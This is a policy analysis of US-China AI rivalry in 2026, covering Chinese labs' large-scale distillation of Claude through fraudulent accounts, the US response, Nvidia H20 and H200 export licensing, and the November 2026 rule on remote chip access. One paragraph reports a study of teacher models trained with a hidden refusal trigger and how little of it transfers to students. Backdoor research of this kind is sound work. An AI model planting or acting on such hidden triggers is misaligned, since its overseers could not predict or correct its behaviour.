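In a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its answer), made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, accounted for over 13 million of them and Moonshot for 3.4 million, and both mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at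 coding and using software tools. DeepSeek accounted for 150,000, in which it had Claude grade answers and respond to politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the report.

By September Anthropic had found much larger campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The daily averages are totals from these sources divided by the number of days.

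| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance data about a single person. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese company was sending sensitive Chinese data to an American one, which gives Beijing its own reason to want the practice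 stopped.

### Washington's response

The White House took up the companies' complaint on 23 April 2026, three weeks before Trump was due in Beijing. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The memo named no companies, Defense One (2026) noted, and imposed no penalties. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them build defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other governments.

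On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would go further, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible. Officials would then publish a list of them and vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. The article, which favours sanctions, argues that this discretion is useful because the president could offer not to freeze assets if the companies stopped copying models.

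On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, made the most detailed official accusation so far in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, another Shanghai start-up. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The documents that Reuters reviewed show that Chinese agencies encourage distillation as a cheap way to bring AI into factories, but the documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

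China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if it used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Although it does not excuse the use of stolen credit cards, the double-standard charge has some merit. American developers trained their own models on large amounts of other people's writing, often without permission, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

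According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the administration had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation as of mid-October. American companies' defences may have had more effect. Anthropic said in October that early results showed its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data to collect. In late November, sources told Reuters that Z.ai had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, partly because such safeguards had improved (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

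### How much distillation explains

Lambert estimated from Anthropic's February figures that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Companies use distilled answers mostly in the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves and need far less text than the first stage. Lambert's total is 7 to 20 times the amount of example answers that Olmo 3 used in later training (about 20 billion tokens), though only 1 to 3 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek first trained V3.

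At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. That probably greatly overstates the useful training data, because coding agents resend much of the earlier conversation with every request, developers discard many answers, and Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work. The security agencies wrote of only "billions of tokens" across all six companies. The phrase may be imprecise, but if they meant it literally, Lambert's conversion is far too high.

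The quality of the examples matters more than their number. The R1 paper contains some of the best evidence of how powerful distillation can be. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One of these, a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters, solved 73 percent of the problems in a hard school mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model with reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, it solved 47 percent. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would make a negligible difference to its next model. He may well be right, since the exchanges served several purposes, but their number alone isn't enough to show that. He also made his estimate before the 12 million exchanges of July.

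Other experiments show more limited gains. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on reasoning produced by GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The table gives the Llama model's scores, in percent, on school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini's reasoning | 51.8 | 12.1 |
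| Claude's reasoning | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| GPT's reasoning | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The reasoning raised scores greatly on the easy problems but by only one to five points on the hard ones. Even the gain on the easy problems probably overstates what the small model learned. Meta's chat version of the same model scores about 78 percent on GSM8K, so the teachers seem mostly to have drawn out an ability that the small model already had.

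A student model can also copy its teacher's habits without gaining all of its skill. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a smaller coding model trained on its work. The student learned all of Claude's types of action, such as searching files and running tests, but its tool use overlapped with Claude's only slightly more when it succeeded (20.4 percent) than when it failed (19.3 percent). *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can match its teacher's main test score while losing other abilities that made the teacher reliable. This may partly explain, along with any tuning to public tests, why Chinese models did so much worse on CAISI's private software test.

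Anthropic also warns that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) offers some indirect support. The researchers trained teacher models to refuse requests whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Student models that learned only from the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, though they did pick up broader traits. The evidence is indirect because ordinary refusals, such as declining to help with a weapon, do not depend on a hidden trigger.

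A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert also doubts it is crucial. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power, and answers bought from Claude cannot replace them.

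The security agencies' evidence about DeepSeek is weaker than their language suggests. They list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1. DeepSeek could have used those eight for later updates, but distilling them cannot explain the original R1 or the $5.6 million figure that the agencies call misleading.

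Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies months on particular skills, especially coding and tool use, where Claude was strongest. It is unlikely to be the main reason they can build near-frontier models. If the American official is right, the new safeguards should slow Chinese progress sharply. But the US also restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers on 19 November, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

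Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because the Chinese successes that seem to show the controls don't work depend on American models. The argument has some merit, but distillation also lets a company short of chips get some of the benefit of American computing power by paying for answers. Lambert thinks that blocking distillation completely is nearly impossible, and that restricting chip sales would do far more.

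### Intellectual property in the official talks

The Trump administration treats large-scale distillation as theft of intellectual property, and US Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting where it amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, Asia Times (2026) listed intellectual property among the main subjects for Xi's planned September visit to Washington.

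China's offer may be worth little, because a model's answers may not be anyone's property. American copyright law protects works by human authors, so text that Claude writes by itself probably has no copyright. Hidden reasoning might count as a trade secret, but a company would have to prove that in court. The two governments could more easily agree to act against the use of stolen cards and fake accounts, which is already a crime in both countries. Chinese companies would then still be free to train on any answers they could get honestly from American models, which American companies also want to prevent.

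## Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips: banned, allowed and refused

Chips should be easier to control than a model's answers, because very few companies make them and customs officers can stop them at a border. But the US government repeatedly changed its mind about which chips China could buy. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American rules. It allowed them again in July, and in December it approved the H200, which is almost seven times as fast. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which blocked most of the chips that Chinese companies wanted. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

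### What the chips can do

The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance, the speed score in the export rules, is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion, for a score of 15,832, which is 6.7 times the H20's. The 2023 rules set a main threshold of 4,800 and a lower one of 2,400 for chips with moderately high performance density, and Nvidia evidently designed the H20 to score just below 2,400.

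| | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 |
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 400 | 900 | 900 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which the Biden administration barred from export to China in 2023. Trump later approved exports of the H200, which equals or beats the H800 in every row of the table.

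The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but its memory is faster than the H800's, which matters when a model is answering users. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters in use from memory. With 70 billion parameters of one byte each, that is 70 gigabytes per token. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 48 for the H800 and 69 for the H200. The H20's slower arithmetic doesn't limit that speed, because each token takes about 140 billion operations and the chip can do enough of them for 2,100 tokens a second.

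On a busy service, a chip can read the model's parameters once and use them for many users. In the same example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users for the H20 and about 206 for the H200. Long conversations make memory more of a constraint again, because the chip must also reread data stored from each user's earlier text. In training, a model processes thousands of tokens in parallel, so the H200 gets nearly the full benefit of its faster arithmetic. The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training but a good one for running models, and R1 and its successors made it more valuable because reasoning models generate a lot of text before they answer.

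### The H20 ban and the 15 percent deal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement covered any chip with the H20's memory speed or link speed, and officials said they were worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. It took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

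The administration reversed itself after about three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to that summer's trade negotiations over rare-earth minerals. He told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

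In August Trump added the condition that Nvidia and its American rival AMD give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 in China. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had talked him down. The deal was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law behind the export controls forbids fees for licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has since said that Nvidia's general counsel considered the government's share illegal, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*.

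Nvidia ended up with almost no H20 revenue to share. On 31 July China's Cyberspace Administration had summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden ways to track the chips or shut them down. Nvidia replied that its chips had none. In August Chinese officials advised companies against buying the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia asked its suppliers to stop working on it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s from August to October, and 15 percent of that is less than $8 million.

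### The H200 and the 25 percent tariff

On 8 December 2025, six weeks after meeting Xi in Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers in China" if the United States received 25 percent. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remained off limits.

BIS put this into a rule on 13 January 2026. It had been refusing such applications by default, but would now consider them case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, and AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900, narrowly qualifies. A seller had to show that its exports would not delay American orders, and could send China no more than half the amount of a product that it sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to be screened and could not use them for military purposes.

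The new payment avoided the constitutional problem by taxing an import. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could bring the chips into the United States, pay a 25 percent tariff on them, and then send them to China. Meeks calls this a workaround. It is probably safer in court than the 15 percent deal, but it has the same flaw of giving the government a financial reason, unrelated to security, to approve sales.

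The licensing records became public on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release them. Its chairman, Brian Mast, used a power in the export control law, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

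All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some recipients were added only after BIS had approved their licences. Chris McGuire, the former official who defended the export controls before Congress in 2025, called it "astonishing" that such companies received over 30 percent of the chips sent to China. The four account for 31 percent of the approvals, but the records don't show who received chips. Mast objected that every application listed the risk of diversion as "low", and that Nvidia's applications named two firms he suspects of being fronts for smugglers. To the Wall Street analyst Stacy Rasgon, the same records didn't look like indiscriminate approval, because BIS had approved only about one chip in four. Rasgon is right about the quantity, but a low approval rate is little evidence of how carefully BIS checked the buyers it approved.

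### What reached China

For months, an American licence was not enough to get Nvidia's H200 into China. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country, and in May American records still listed the chips as "approved, not shipped". On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

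ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent took China's first known deliveries of H200s in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing was approving imports one at a time, but that most of the chips each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of them were in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

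On 19 September, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed H200s. Yet Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. The most likely explanation for this apparent contradiction is that Beijing let small batches through while blocking large ones, and that Nvidia counted some chips as sold before they entered the mainland.

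AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report of 6 November, supports this account. Two people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small numbers had entered China through intermediaries. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At roughly $30,000 per H200, $2.4 billion in sales would amount to only about 80,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the sources' estimate was much too high.

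Even 10,000 H200s are useful to a developer. A company with that many could repeat the training run for DeepSeek's V3 in about 12 days. The original run took almost two months on 2,048 H800s, each of which does arithmetic as fast as an H200.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned the week before, after allegations about his relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Selling the chips had become much riskier politically, and Beijing was refusing most of the deliveries anyway.

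### Why Beijing refused

Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers on China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing was overruling these companies, probably for several reasons.

In 2025, Chinese officials cited security as their reason for discouraging purchases. When the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia, it pointed to American politicians' calls for chips that report their location. The suspicion has some basis, since Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling. A chip that reports its location can't necessarily be shut down remotely, but a Chinese buyer would find it very hard to prove that a chip has no such function. The April ban had also just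 shown Beijing that Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Lutnick's remark about addiction, which Chinese officials found insulting according to the Financial Times, gave them another reason to discourage purchases.

But security cannot be the main reason for what Beijing did in 2026. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models. A government that seriously expected sabotage would be unlikely to let its leading developers train their most valuable models on those chips. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips to run their models.

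This division of work makes sense as industrial policy. The H200's advantage over Chinese chips matters most in training, while running models is easier to move to Huawei's Ascend and other domestic chips. That work also creates steady demand, which gives Chinese chipmakers revenue and customers who report faults. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If imports were unlimited, most companies would buy from Nvidia and Huawei would lose that demand.

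Refusing the chips may also have helped China in trade negotiations. In September 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. Turning down a concession also makes it look less valuable, so the other side cannot ask for much in return. The evidence for 2026 is weaker. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the US trade representative said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, so if Beijing was holding out for better chips, it apparently did not say so during the visit.

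The policy hurt Chinese companies, which looked for other ways to get computing power. Until November they could rent better chips in foreign data centers. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with American export rules. At list price, the order was worth more than $35 billion, over 14 times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200s in the quarter.

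### The American argument over selling

Huang argued for years that the United States gains by selling chips to China. Developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, and moving to Huawei means rewriting and retesting much of that work. Huang's argument is that as long as Chinese developers use Nvidia, they improve an American product and Washington keeps some influence over them. If Nvidia leaves, he argues, Huawei can grow in a protected home market before it competes abroad. He repeated the point about Huawei when he defended the sales after resigning, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

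Supporters of sales also say that the Chinese market pays for Nvidia's research. That argument was reasonable in early 2025, when the H20 brought in billions of dollars a quarter, but it is weak now because the company can evidently pay for its research without the H200 trade. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and licensed H200s made up about 2 percent of it. Customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5 percent, or $11 billion, and more than three-quarters of their spending went on products other than the H200.

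The argument about dependence is better, but it works only if China lets itself become dependent. Since August 2025, Beijing has itself protected Huawei's market, regardless of what Washington permitted. Huang's defenders can reply that the April 2025 ban caused this. Nvidia was selling H20s freely until then, and Chinese officials turned decisively against them only after the United States had shown how easily it could stop the supply. This reply has some merit, but Bloomberg reported as early as September 2024 that Chinese officials were steering companies away from the H20, so the ban probably sped up an existing policy.

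Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the AI industry's best-known opponent of the sales. He thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and in January 2026 he compared selling the H200 to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. On this view, China has enough engineers, electricity and data but is held back by a lack of computing power. Chips sold to a civilian company also free up other chips for military work, so checking each buyer would not remove the danger. Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in their positions, since Nvidia profits from selling the chips and Anthropic competes with the companies that would buy them.

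The best evidence for Amodei's side comes from China. DeepSeek's chief executive had already said that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used most of the company's computing power, while American companies could devote much of theirs to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent at most. The tripling of H200 prices also suggests a severe shortage, although Beijing's import limits caused part of it.

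Rasgon replies that H200 shipments to China were "a rounding error", which is true for Nvidia, but their importance for national security depends on how much they add to China's supply. The approved total of 879,868 chips would have added a lot. Counted as H200s, they equal about 5.9 million H20s in arithmetic speed, and the AMD chips among them are faster than H200s. The opponents' fears would have been well founded if all of the chips had arrived, but if about 80,000 did, the sales helped several companies train models without transforming the competition between the two countries.

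Beijing let in a limited number of H200s, for the work that Huawei's chips do worst, and kept most of the Chinese market closed to Nvidia. As a result, the sales gave the United States little of the influence that Huang promised and added less to China's computing power than Amodei feared. But Beijing could have relaxed its limits at any time, and the American licences already allowed far more chips than it was letting in.

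Congress has been moving towards the opponents' position. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that consensus was growing for limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Republicans were trying to add restrictions to the annual defence bill, and a separate proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips. From 1 to 3 December, lawmakers privately questioned people about Nvidia's H20 and H200 sales. Meeks expects Huang and Nvidia's general counsel to face more questions in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027*.

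## Chips outside China: from the 2025 diffusion rule to the 2026 rule on rented computing

Chinese companies can also use American chips that they cannot legally import by buying them from smugglers or by renting time on chips in foreign data centers over the internet. Renting was legal until 19 November 2026, because the American controls applied to the delivery of a chip and not to its use by a customer elsewhere. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

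Since late 2023, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary has needed an American licence to receive advanced chips, a requirement BIS restated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent all of them to that subsidiary.

### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS tried to limit how many advanced chips could go to most of the world. Its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" required licences worldwide for the chips and, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, for the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exceptions depended on which of three groups a country belonged to.

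| Group | Countries | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan | No cap for companies based there |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore and Israel | A cap for each country |
| Embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and others under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | Almost none |

The cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million points of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each score 15,832, so the cap came to about 50,000 of either chip. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year did not count towards the cap.

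Data center companies could exceed the caps if BIS approved them as trusted operators. A company based in a partner country could then build almost anywhere, as long as it kept at least 75 percent of its computing power in partner countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country of the middle group. American companies also had to keep half of their computing power in the United States. A company based in the middle group could build up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100 chips in a country by the end of 2027. Operators had to meet standards for physical and computer security, vet their staff and report to BIS.

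The caps would have made smuggling harder, because a smuggler needs foreign buyers whose large orders look normal. But the caps would also have rationed chips for many countries that had done nothing wrong. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the partner group, and the European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Nvidia called the rule misguided. Microsoft argued that countries in the middle group would turn to China for their chips. That was a reasonable long-term worry but a weak one for 2025, because Chinese companies were short of good chips themselves.

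Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) cites protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Trump was also touring the Gulf that week, and his hosts wanted far more chips than the caps allowed. BIS issued the replacement 18 months later.

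The diffusion rule would have only partly restricted Chinese renting of chips abroad. It would have limited how many chips reached countries such as Malaysia, leaving fewer to rent. But its control on model parameters did not apply to open-weight models such as those of DeepSeek and Moonshot.

### How many chips smugglers move

In December 2025, on the same day that Trump approved H200 sales to China, the US Justice Department revealed a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about seven months. Workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company called Sandkyan. A Texas businessman had pleaded guilty.

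A much bigger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the Californian server manufacturer Super Micro. They allegedly sent servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. Prosecutors said that at least $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the group set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. At roughly $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $510 million pays for about 10,000 chips.

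Court cases cover only the smugglers who get caught. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Its researchers extrapolated from press reports and other partial evidence, and the range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. The Financial Times counted only the sales its reporters could trace through contracts, company filings and interviews. It found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips were sold in China in the three months after the H20 ban, or about 20,000 chips at $50,000 each.

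If the Super Micro allegations are true, a single route moved about 10,000 chips in weeks. That makes the bottom of the think tank's range look too low, though its estimate was for the previous year. None of this evidence helps much in judging the top of the range. Even a few thousand smuggled chips in one place matter a great deal to a single developer, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048.

It can be hard to tell smuggling from renting. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, provides Chinese customers with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which was legal until November. American authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would be a crime. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list,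 and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company. The businesswoman whose ties to Jensen Huang led to his resignation used to run Megaspeed. An inspector who finds the right number of servers in Malaysia can rule out that those servers were smuggled, but still doesn't know who is using them.

### What Chinese companies rented

Several leading Chinese developers appear to have used chips abroad. The New York Times reported, according to The Business Times, that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of having access to GB300s in Thailand, possibly to train its models. Buying the servers without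 a licence would have broken the 2023 rules, but renting them would not have.

Moonshot needed more chips. That same week it stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it could not serve them all, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). By November it was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

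Foreign data centers were attractive because they had better chips than China could buy. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Washington does not allow into China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the January 2026 rule on H200 sales required applicants to list their remote users in China. But a Malaysian company renting out Blackwell chips did not have to list such users.

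### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the supply of chips to data centers that rent computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It does not regulate the renting directly. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies. The bureau will decide each application on its merits. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, so sellers cannot avoid the requirement by not asking questions.

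A significant volume means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That is about 758 H200s, or roughly 200 of the B300 chips used in GB300 servers. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster that scored about 32 million, well over the limit. With 758 H200s, the same training run would take about five months instead of two. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips in one place to train a model like V3 slowly, but K3 has four times as many parameters and probably needed far more computing power.

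The limit also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and work as one. Otherwise, an operator could avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster among several buildings. A Chinese company may still be able to rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected operators. It could use this to answer customers' questions or run separate experiments, but it would be poorly suited to a large training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange results.

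The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media show their users. BIS considers these less dangerous. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, but it may be hard to police, because a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model within a day.

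Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS has real power over them because they will want Nvidia's next chips, though it has less over any operator content with the chips it has. Morrison Foerster also reports that BIS made "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have good reason to contest those assertions.

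BIS also now requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Like the diffusion rule, this treats some friendly countries as risky, but it covers five countries instead of most of the world and sets no caps. BIS can add countries, and it threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. The same document formally repealed the diffusion rule.

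### Three days before Shenzhen

The administration released the rule on 16 November, as Trump left for Asia. It took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), which suggests that he may have wanted something to bargain with.

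Politics in Washington is probably a better explanation. Huang had resigned the week before, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

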